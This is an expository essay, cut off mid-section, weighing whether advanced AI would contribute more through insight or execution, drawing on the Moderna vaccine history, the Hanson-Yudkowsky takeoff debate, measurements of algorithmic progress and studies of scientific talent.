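# Would advanced AI's advantage lie mainly in insight or in execution?

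## What do "insight" and "execution" mean, and what is in dispute?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change science and the economy by having better ideas than people, or by doing vast amounts of ordinary work cheaply and in many places at once. Most forecasts include both but differ over which would matter more. The answer affects what AI developers build. A company has reason to train its systems on mathematics and biology if it expects the gains to come from discovery, and on office software if it expects them to come from ordinary labour. The disagreement reflects an older, more general question about how much of progress comes from ideas and how much from the labour of carrying them out.

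### An example: the Moderna vaccine

The American company Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, developed one of the first COVID-19 vaccines. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, date the release of the virus's genetic sequence to 10 January 2020. Within 24 hours the developers had designed the protein that the vaccine would teach the body to recognise, and within five days they had begun to produce clinical-grade material. According to Clinical Trials Arena, a trade publication, they settled on the vaccine candidate on 13 January. The first volunteer received an injection on 16 March, and the US drug regulator authorised emergency use on 18 December, 343 days after the release of the sequence. Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge (2021), in *Hearing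 Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*, instead dated the release to 11 January and gave the time from sequence to human testing as 63 days, which fits a count from 13 January.

The insight behind the COVID-19 vaccine came before these dates, so they do not show a few days of insight followed by eleven months of execution. NIH's history of the vaccine goes back to the 1960s, when a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), an infection that can kill children, made the disease worse in recipients. Barney Graham, later one of the leaders of the COVID-19 work, found two causes. The RSV vaccine had provoked an immune response that resembled an allergy. Inactivating the virus for the vaccine had also changed it into the shape it takes after fusing with a cell, so antibodies could bind to it without blocking infection. Graham and Jason McLellan worked out the viral protein's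 shape before fusion, and a vaccine that copied this shape produced antibodies 16 times as potent.

They then turned to coronaviruses and, with colleagues, found that two small substitutions hold the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells, in its pre-fusion shape. The substitutions worked in the virus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) and in several of its relatives. In January 2020 the team made the same two changes to the new virus's spike on a computer, without further experiments to check them. This step applied an existing method rather than inventing a new one. Vanderbilt University's *A Dose of Hope* (2021) describes the key to the vaccine as more than 30 years in the making. Moderna had already raised over $5 billion in ten years of work on medicines made from messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for building a protein.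 It had also run nine trials of mRNA vaccines, with more than 2,000 volunteers.

Once the vaccine was designed, the remaining work was of a different kind. The developers enrolled 30,000 people in the final trial and waited for enough of them to fall ill. By 25 November, NIH reported, 196 participants had developed symptomatic COVID-19 at least 14 days after their second injection, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. Cleverness could not have made those infections happen sooner, although a larger trial would have. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit of the federal vaccine programme by the US Government Accountability Office, shows how much also depended on administration and supplies. One vaccine company reviewed its mid-stage trial data in three weeks instead of the six months it might normally have taken. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that suppliers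 used to ship within a week. Officials sped up visas for the technicians who installed foreign equipment, and companies began large-scale manufacture before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

Whether insight or execution mattered more depends on what is held fixed. If we count from 10 January 2020, with all the earlier science in place, faster thinking at the design stage could have saved a day or two out of 343, while a data review of the usual six months could have pushed authorisation well into 2021. If we count from 1985, where Vanderbilt's account of the research begins, the stabilised spike and the mRNA technology can no longer be taken as given. Without them, the developers would not have known which shape to copy, and they would have had to use an older method in which the cell lines and clinical-grade protein alone typically take more than a year, as Corbett and colleagues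 note. The credit also cannot be divided into shares that add up to a hundred per cent, because the vaccine had to be both designed and manufactured before it could protect anyone.

### Insight, execution and routine labour

Insight means finding an idea, method or question that was not an obvious application of what people already knew. One example is the discovery that an RSV vaccine should copy the pre-fusion shape of the virus's protein. Execution is all the work that turns an idea into a result, including engineering, running experiments, administration, logistics and manufacture. Routine labour is the part of execution that applies known procedures, such as scheduling, purchasing, record-keeping and standard coding. Much of execution is far from routine. Moderna, for example, needed years to develop the fatty particle that carries mRNA into cells.

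Execution can be divided further by what the work requires. Digital work, such as writing software or analysing trial data, needs only a computer. Coordination and administration, such as booking factory time, recruiting volunteers and satisfying a regulator, depend on other people's replies and consent. Physical work, such as handling mice or filling vials, needs hands or machines in a particular place. An AI system that runs in a data centre can do digital work directly, but it has to wait for people when it coordinates, and it can do physical work only through robots or human helpers.

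*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, makes a similar division. It sorts the tasks in research jobs into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex use of a computer and those that need someone physically present. Coordination deserves its own category, which this scheme lacks, because people may wait a week for a reply to a message that took a second to write.

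Some activities are hard to classify as insight or execution. The most common example is choosing which experiment to run. A technician who picks the next dose from a standard series is doing routine labour. Graham and McLellan's decision to study coronaviruses, when nobody had structural information about them, was much closer to insight, even though it produced no result by itself. Skill at such choices is usually called research taste, and a choice counts as insight if existing knowledge did not make it obvious.

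Execution can also involve small ideas. When vial filling held back deliveries in early 2021, Moderna proposed putting more vaccine in each vial, enough for up to 15 doses, so that the same production lines could produce more. That probably wasn't insight by the definition above, though somebody had to think of it. Much depends on what counts as "obvious", which varies from person to person. In 2020, the two substitutions in the spike were an obvious step for people who had spent years on MERS, but they may not have been obvious to many other virologists.

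### How inputs limit one another

The dispute about AI uses several terms from economics. A bottleneck is an input that limits the result no matter how plentiful the other inputs become. If a vaccine plant can brew ten million doses a month but fill vials for only six million, it can ship only six million, even if it adds a second brewing tank.

Complementarity is the degree to which inputs need one another. When it is high, more of one input helps little without more of the others. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei gives the example of an air force, which gains little from extra pilots once it has run out of planes. Most cases are milder, such as a kitchen with one stove, where a second cook increases the number of meals but doesn't double it.

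Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, applies the same reasoning to intelligence. Returns to intelligence are how much faster or better a task goes when someone or something smarter does it and all else stays the same. They were plausibly high in the search for the right shape of the RSV protein and close to nil in the wait for 196 infections. Amodei lists several things that can limit intelligence, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

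He thinks some of these limits are looser than they look. He writes that the mRNA vaccines took nine months to approve (which fits Moderna's if counted from the first injection in March) and arguably should have taken about two. But the evidence behind the authorisation included about two months of monitoring for side effects, according to GAO, and Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart. Approval in two months would have required regulators to accept less evidence, which is a change of rules rather than better thinking. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, responded to his discussion of limiting factors by stressing human imperfections and existing institutional and legal constraints.

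The output elasticity of an input is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. Epoch AI puts the figure for labour in the US economy at about 0.6, so one per cent more labour yields roughly 0.6 per cent more output. An elasticity describes small changes from the present position. In the air force, extra pilots add a lot while planes stand idle but nothing once every plane has its crew, so their elasticity falls to zero. We therefore can't work out the effect of a thousandfold increase in one input by multiplying today's elasticity by a thousand.

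Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If four bakers with two ovens make 100 loaves a day, and a year later the same bakers make 103 with the same ovens and hours, total factor productivity has risen by three per cent. The cause may be a new strain of yeast or a better order of work, and the statistic does not distinguish them. Epoch AI lists research, better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge among the sources of this growth. Growth in total factor productivity is therefore not a measure of insight.

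### Three disputes that people run together

People who argue about insight and execution may be asking different questions. A historian may want to know what has driven progress so far. An investor or a government may care more about where AI's advantage over people would be largest, and a worker about which kind of work AI will take over first. Evidence on one of these questions often does little to settle the others.

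The main source of past progress may differ from the main advantage of future AI. Even if a handful of great ideas drove most of the progress in medicine, AI might still contribute most through execution, because laboratories may have more promising ideas than they have the staff and money to test. If progress has instead come mainly from patient execution, that may be because insight was always scarce, and AI's main contribution could be to supply much more of it.

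The order in which AI takes over tasks is also separate from the size of its effect. The order depends on how hard each task is for a machine and how much harm its mistakes would do, while the size depends on what the tasks are worth. For example, AI might take over a hospital group's billing in 2027 and save two per cent of the budget. In 2035, a later system might find a cure for a disease whose treatment had taken up ten per cent. An observer in 2030 who saw only the billing software would have been right that AI would automate routine work first, but wrong to conclude that this would be its largest effect.

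Two opposing views recur in this debate. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner, which would compress decades of scientific discovery into a few years. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over ordinary labour across the whole economy, and to create most of its value there rather than in research. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei used his "country of geniuses" image again in a January 2026 essay, this time to warn of a threat to national security.

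The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Amodei's forecast relies on a great deal of execution, since his geniuses also order materials and direct experiments. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to automate all research, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. They disagree with Amodei about whether automating research or automating other work would add more. They also predict that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. Amodei's forecast doesn't cover the order in which AI acquires these abilities, because it starts when a system can already do nearly everything a person can do at a computer and covers the five to ten years after that. If AI automated much ordinary office work before then, it would confirm part of what Erdil and Barnett expect without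 contradicting Amodei.

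## Has progress come from a few large ideas or from many small improvements?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent half a year arguing about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI might improve itself within weeks until it could outdo the rest of the world, which he called "foom". Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. As Scott Alexander describes this view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention, such as the steam engine, gives others a starting point for the next, such as the railway. Much of the argument was about how progress had worked in the past, because a single project can get far ahead only if its own ideas are worth more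 than everything its competitors find and share.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky argued

In the posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson began with the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that a team should build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and continue in this way. By 1968 his team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart had failed because he lacked a few key insights. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of people who build and use them. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team differed from a self-improving AI in how quickly its output improved its own abilities. A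 mouse did little to make Engelbart's programmers more inventive, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program might become a better programmer. Engelbart's team is weak evidence either way, because it is a single case and it ran out of money.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, defined an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He described two other ways progress can jump. In a cascade, one improvement leads to a different one, as when farming led to regular trade, then to records of debt, then to writing. In a cycle, the output of a process drives more of the same process, as in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team assembled in Chicago in 1942. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split k further atoms on average. The reaction dies away if k is 0.9994, but at 1.0006, the value Fermi reached, it doubled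 every two minutes. Adding a single layer of bricks to the reactor can make that difference, so progress can jump without a large new idea.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) considers an AI that improves itself. If ability y grows at a constant rate m, then y = mt. If the growth rate is proportional to current ability, then dy/dt = my, and growth is exponential. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to level off or to accelerate explosively. He thought it would proceed at a pace people could follow only if diminishing returns offset the acceleration by just the right amount, which he considered unlikely. A commenter pointed out that m can take any value, so the equation alone does not determine whether growth is slow or fast.

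After he and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, Hanson (2011) wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key question was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If there are a few big ones, the first AI to find one could use it to find the next before anyone else caught up. He excluded from this question any advantages that every AI team would have, such as the speed of computer chips.

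### Which of their arguments hold up

Hanson listed six reasons that Yudkowsky had given for expecting such insights to remain undiscovered. Two came from human psychology: people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and people make systematic errors in reasoning. Hanson replied that the correlation could arise from who has children with whom, from abilities that support one another, or from some chemical resource that the whole brain uses. The errors might result from thinking quickly and with few resources. We can't learn much about undiscovered designs from either observation. If clever and less clever people have the same kind of brain, as Hanson supposed, we can't infer from their differences what another kind would do. The errors do show room for improvement, but that improvement could come from many small corrections.

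Two more reasons were that humans completely dominate chimpanzees and that chimpanzees cannot work as scientists. Hanson attributed the difference to language and culture, which let people accumulate knowledge but bring little benefit until there is enough of both. He also remarked that most animals refuse to obey people even when they are clever enough to understand the orders. This reply is weak, since it doesn't explain why chimpanzees raised among people never learn to do science. His reply about culture is stronger, although the capacity for language must have required some change in the brain.

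Yudkowsky's own post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, however, attributes the gap between chimpanzees and humans to a series of improvements that set one another off, rather than to one great improvement. His *Hard Takeoff* claims only that the gap "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence, and his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) returns to how to divide the credit for it. The chimpanzee comparison therefore supports his view that abilities can change abruptly more than it supports the idea that a single insight could cause such a change.

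The remaining two reasons were that the invention of science had sped up many fields at once, and that researchers who aimed at general AI concentrated on architecture, the overall design of a system. Hanson answered that science had needed enough people in contact with one another and no change to the brain, and that most AI researchers worked on small insights. Science is the stronger reason. It sped up progress almost everywhere, but it did so by changing how people organised their work, which is only loosely comparable to changing the design of a mind. What researchers choose to study is weak evidence of what will succeed.

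Hanson gave five reasons of his own. He wrote that studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small innovations, and that the rarer large ones need small ones to support them. The first humans, the first farmers and the first industrialists began growing faster but had no immediate jump in population, so he inferred that the decisive changes were better ways of spreading innovations. Older AI researchers regarded most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. Doug Lenat, whose program Eurisko Yudkowsky admired, concluded that AI lacked knowledge more than architecture and went on to build Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand. Finally, most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation.

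Some of Hanson's reasons have held up better than others. The inference about growth rates rests on three events, each open to other explanations. The lore of older researchers is weaker evidence than Hanson wanted, because a rearrangement of old parts can also be a major advance. Lenat was right that AI needed far more knowledge, but the leading systems acquired it by learning from text, without Cyc. The reasons about small innovations and cheap hardware can be tested against history.

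### Inventions and the improvements that made them useful

In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguished macroinventions, which are radical ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, the small steps that improve and adapt them. He credited microinventions with most gains in productivity but argued that they would run into diminishing returns without occasional macroinventions. The historian of technology Nathan Rosenberg stressed that most inventions are crude at first and that much of their value comes from later work by makers and users.

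The steam engine fits both accounts. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 burned so much coal that it was rarely practical outside coal mines. Some sixty years later John Smeaton roughly doubled its efficiency through careful measurement and better construction, without any new principle. James Watt thought of a new principle in 1765, condensing the steam in a separate chamber, but his engines went into commercial use only in 1776, after John Wilkinson had built a machine that could bore cylinders accurately enough.

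Hanson is broadly right that measured gains come mostly from many small improvements. This does not mean that large ideas matter less. Watt's engine needed Wilkinson's cylinders, but engineers could not have worked for decades on improving the separate condenser if Watt or someone else had not thought of it.

If one person had not made a particular discovery, someone else might have. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. They argued that such ideas become nearly inevitable once the knowledge they depend on exists. In 1961 Robert Merton went further and proposed that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries seem to have a single author only because the others working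 on them stopped when they heard the news.

Lists of duplicate discoveries have a weakness, since a compiler who looks for duplicates will find them and may count two rather different devices as one invention. The lists also don't make talent worthless. Merton observed that other people had also made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries, and concluded that a genius does alone what would otherwise take many lesser scientists. On that view, a brilliant AI would make discoveries sooner, by months in a crowded field and perhaps by decades in a neglected one. Amodei thinks talent matters more than this in biology, where he believes the same few people make many of the great discoveries.

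### Splitting AI's progress into separate innovations

AI offers a more precise test, because researchers can retrain a model with an innovation removed. The usual measure is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute is a tenfold gain in efficiency. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which innovations produced this gain.

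The leading candidate for a large idea is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It processes all the words of a passage in parallel and learns which ones are relevant to each other. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one word at a time.

Gundlach and colleagues replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same performance. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, made the small model 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

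They then trained LSTMs, early-style transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes. For each design they fitted the curve

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, 1.9 is the part of it that no model could remove, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each design. A higher α means that extra compute reduces the loss faster. α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the later refinements gave an advantage that stays roughly constant with scale. The LSTM improves more slowly, so the transformers' advantage over it grows with scale. The fitted values imply that each hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the modern transformer's advantage by about 3.6.

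Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10²² operations, and obtained a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch from the LSTM to an early transformer contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text, contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms. On that basis, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the gain, and adding Chinchilla scaling brings the share to 88 per cent. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the innovations together would give a gain of only about 20 times.

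The exact totals are very uncertain. If the difference between the LSTM's α and the transformer's were a quarter larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at a point that the experiments covered. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, objected that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations while the conclusions extended to 10²³. Researchers have also spent years tuning transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. But the transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, provided that the fitted curves continue well beyond the range of the experiments.

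This finding weakens an older argument for gradual progress, because a single idea can produce a smooth curve of improvement. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of programs for chess, Go and several mathematical problems. Grace found that improvements "tend to be incremental" and form a fairly smooth curve over the years, which seems to fit Hanson's view that progress comes from many small steps. In a hypothetical case from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), developers adopt one idea, the transformer, in 2018 and then only build bigger models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale, the usual method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even though nobody had improved them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*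 (2026) also rejects the standard model, in which better algorithms multiply the value of compute equally at every scale.

### Better data and more compute

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may have mattered more than most changes to the models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. Judged by performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest step, the switch to transformers. Patel and Han add that many recipe changes made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small runs cannot reveal. They also note that careful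 selection of text may matter less for large models.

Most of the better data came from scraping more of the web and filtering it more cleverly. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trying them out. If he is right, much of the progress since 2019 was closer to execution than to insight. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge similarly describes 2022 to 2024 as a period in which developers largely scaled up models and data, and he sees signs of larger algorithmic changes since.

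The cost of matching GPT-2 appears to have fallen through several improvements, none of which stands out. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 on computing to train it in 2019, and by 2026 a program called nanochat could match it for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author disclaims any expertise in training such models, guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering optimisations 2.5 and better data 8. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, assign 72 per cent to the transformer, but GPT-2 already used the transformer, so this comparison excludes that gain.

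Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), made a similar point to Hanson's about hardware in his well-known 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that use growing compute, above all search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human expertise. In his examples, which included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in researchers' knowledge helped for a while, until simpler methods with more compute did better.

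The essay supports Hanson on old methods and cheap hardware, but it counts against Cyc and the idea of reaching general AI by collecting thousands of hand-made insights. It also leaves a large role for ideas, because someone has to find the methods that make good use of compute. According to the fitted curves, anyone who had stayed with LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times more compute by 2023 to match even an early transformer.

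Such methods can be hard to recognise without a great deal of compute. Chinchilla scaling corrected a rule from 2020 that worked well enough at the model sizes its discoverers had tested. The mistake became costly only in much larger models. Finding it required many training runs, so this insight depended on execution that few organisations could afford.

### Who predicted better?

Readers have since gone back to the 2008 debate to see who came closer. Hanson's case is strongest on compute. Yudkowsky guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's, and he expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware. Over the following years, developers increased compute enormously, and most of the major advances relied on it. Yudkowsky has suggested that they needed so much because researchers understood so little. That may be true, but the record of human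 researchers can't show whether it is. Hanson also expected AI projects to settle on similar designs and learn from one another, while Yudkowsky thought that incompatible designs would prevent projects from using one another's improvements. Most leading systems now use transformers, and an improvement found in one usually works in others.

Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, which he considered almost entirely bogus and Hanson considered promising. He also claimed support from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned only by playing against itself, without drawing on centuries of human skill at Go, and it surpassed earlier versions that had studied human games. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for quick progress in narrow tools.

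Language models are a better test because they do so many things, and each side can cite a feature of them in its favor. The models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. They also have a fairly simple design that works across many subjects. Yudkowsky has said that he expected something like this and that Hanson did not, although it is hard to find a plain statement of the prediction in the 2008 exchange.

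Both Yudkowsky and Hanson could cite the transformer as evidence. It made problems in language, vision and speech easier to solve, so it fits Yudkowsky's definition of an insight almost exactly. But its inventors combined existing components, including attention, which lets a network weigh the parts of its input against one another. That fits the lore Hanson cited about rearranging old architectures.

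The size of the transformer's contribution also depends on what came later. In the smallest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which a good desktop computer of 2008 could have run in days, all the innovations they tested, including the transformer, were together worth a factor of about eight. The gain reached a factor of several hundred only because companies spent years buying chips, collecting text and keeping enormous training runs stable. This history therefore contains one large step in ideas, but most of the hours of work went into engineering.

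Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly wanted to know whether one team could use an idea this large to get far ahead of everyone else. The transformer did not give Google such a lead. Google published the design, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. This fits Hanson's expectation that valuable ideas spread, but it does not fully test Yudkowsky's, which was about an AI that finds such ideas itself and uses each one to find the next before competitors can copy that idea.

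## Is creative talent the scarce input in discovery?

Ideas as valuable as the transformer are rare, perhaps because few people are capable of having them. If so, AI systems with that capability could make discovery much faster. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that this is true of biology. If discovery instead has to wait for instruments, money or slow experiments, adding talent would soon stop helping.

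### Amodei's argument from biology

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. Many are general tools or techniques for measuring what happens in living things or for changing it precisely. One is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that scientists adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. Living things are complicated and clean data about them are scarce, and Amodei thinks such tools matter so much because they ease both problems.

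He then claims that the rate of major discoveries could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented, creative researchers. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than a long random search. Many discoveries could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small or began as afterthoughts, so he thinks ingenuity counted for more than money. Many discoveries also do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

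Amodei concludes that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots or human staff, and analyses the data. He limits his estimate to a tenfold acceleration because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Both would be a hundredfold acceleration, but a few rounds of slow experiments could take up a whole year and only part of a decade.

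These figures are Amodei's own estimates, and he doesn't count the discoveries or explain how he divides the credit for progress. His conclusion also depends on his belief that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries and would speed up with them. If major discoveries accounted for exactly half of progress, the other half continued at its old pace, and the two halves added together, a tenfold rise in major discoveries would make progress 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress rather than 100.

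### Do the same people succeed because of skill?

Some scientists would make several important discoveries even if luck alone decided which papers were important, because they publish so much. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tested this explanation on 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. The paper with the most citations in the ten years after its publication was equally likely to be a physicist's first, last or any in between.

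They first tried a model in which every paper draws its impact from the same distribution, so that physicists differ only in how many papers they write. The model did not fit. Physicists with one very highly cited paper usually had a consistent record of well-cited work, which luck and output alone could not reproduce. A second model fitted much better:

impact = Q × p

Here p is the potential of a project, which each scientist draws at random, and Q is a number specific to each scientist that stays constant throughout a career. A physicist who writes 100 papers can expect the most-cited one to receive about 250 citations if their Q is 10, but only about 30 if it is 1.2. Writing twice as many papers would add more than 50 citations to that top paper for the physicist with the higher Q, and about seven for the one with the lower Q.

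Luck affects a single paper's impact more than Q does. In the fitted model, the logarithm of p (luck) has a variance of 0.93, the logarithm of Q has a variance of 0.21, and the two are uncorrelated. Luck therefore accounts for about four fifths of the variation in the logarithm of impact, and Q accounts for the rest.

Amodei is right that repeated success reflects more than chance, but Q may not measure talent. Sinatra and colleagues could not explain where differences in Q come from, and they note that education, the quality of a scientist's institution or the size of a field might contribute. Merton described the Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists receive more credit and resources than unknown ones for similar work. This makes their next success easier.

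If this advantage kept growing, Q should rise over a career, but it generally did not. For 95 per cent of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their work by no more than chance would produce. This is evidence against an advantage that builds up steadily, but not against one that a scientist gains early and keeps, such as a place in a famous laboratory. The main sample also excludes people who left research early, and a well-cited physics paper is far more common than the discoveries Amodei has in mind.

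### Late, small and independent discoveries

The history of CRISPR is less clear than Amodei's summary of it. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences, whose function they did not know, in the DNA of a gut bacterium. In 2005 several groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. They could see this only because other scientists had by then sequenced many viruses and bacteria. Experiments confirmed in 2007 that the system protects bacteria against infection. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that they could direct one of the system's proteins to cut DNA at a chosen place.

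For most of the 25 years, then, biologists did not know that they were looking at an immune system. A cleverer biologist in 1990 might have guessed it but would have had few viral sequences to check the guess against. The programmable tool came five years after the experiments of 2007. Virginijus Šikšnys and his colleagues independently reached a similar result in 2012, as Merton would have expected.

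Journals also caused some avoidable delay. Several rejected a paper by Francisco Mojica, one of the scientists who matched the sequences to viruses, before one accepted it. Amodei mentions such cases himself and says that a lack of support from other scientists often holds back promising work for years, as it did with mRNA vaccines. But the scientists in these examples already had the ideas and lacked money or recognition, so the examples don't show a shortage of creative people. Better judgement among reviewers and funders would have helped them, whereas more researchers with good ideas would have increased the competition for grants. AI systems that need laboratories for their experiments would face the same competition, unless they also helped funders choose better.

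Amodei's observation about small projects may come from a biased sample, because people tell stories about the ones that worked. Suppose biologists start 1,000 small projects and 10 large ones, and that nine small projects and one large one lead to major discoveries. Nine out of ten discoveries come from small projects, but a large project is about eleven times as likely to succeed. If a large project costs a hundred times as much as a small one, the small projects are still the better investment. To compare ingenuity with money, we would need to know about the failures and the costs, which Amodei's essay doesn't cover.

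Small projects can also depend on large earlier ones. Amodei's proof of principle for AI is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which succeeded where decades of careful physical modelling had not. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories around the world had spent about fifty years measuring. It found patterns in the archive that people had missed, so the example supports high returns to intelligence, but only once somebody has collected the data.

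Amodei's last reason, that many discoveries are independent, matters only if enough of them are already within reach. He suspects hundreds are. A rough calculation from his other figures gives a smaller number. If one major discovery becomes possible each year, and each is made 25 years later, about 25 are within reach at any given time. AI systems that made ten a year would run out of them in about three years. If the delay were five years, as with CRISPR after 2007, only five discoveries would be within reach.

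This calculation leaves out discoveries that people would never have made without AI, and nobody knows how many of those there are. It also leaves out the further discoveries that a new tool makes possible. But ten discoveries a year for a decade would have to come largely from these two sources, so the late arrival of known discoveries is weak evidence for that pace.

### What happens when scientists disappear

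The value of talent is hard to measure by comparing successful and unsuccessful institutions, because good scientists move to places that already have money and equipment. Economists have therefore looked for events that removed scientists for reasons unrelated to how their research was going.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of losing scientists and losing physical capital at German universities. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of the scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of the physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and this reduction did not last.

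By this measure, losing people was four times as harmful as losing buildings, and losing leading scientists was especially harmful. The difference in how long the harm lasted may matter even more for judging whether talent is scarce. A government with enough money can rebuild a laboratory in a few years, but a university that has lost its best physicists may struggle to attract others of the same quality.

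Waldinger did not separate insight from execution, however. A dismissed professor took away ideas as well as practical skill in running experiments and the ability to train students. Research then relied less on expensive equipment, so the same comparison today might favour people by a smaller margin. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so German universities lost more than science as a whole did.

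In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They used a program that compares keywords, titles and abstracts to find the articles most closely related to each of these scientists' recent papers, and treated each group as a small subfield. This gave 3,076 subfields that had each lost an eminent scientist.

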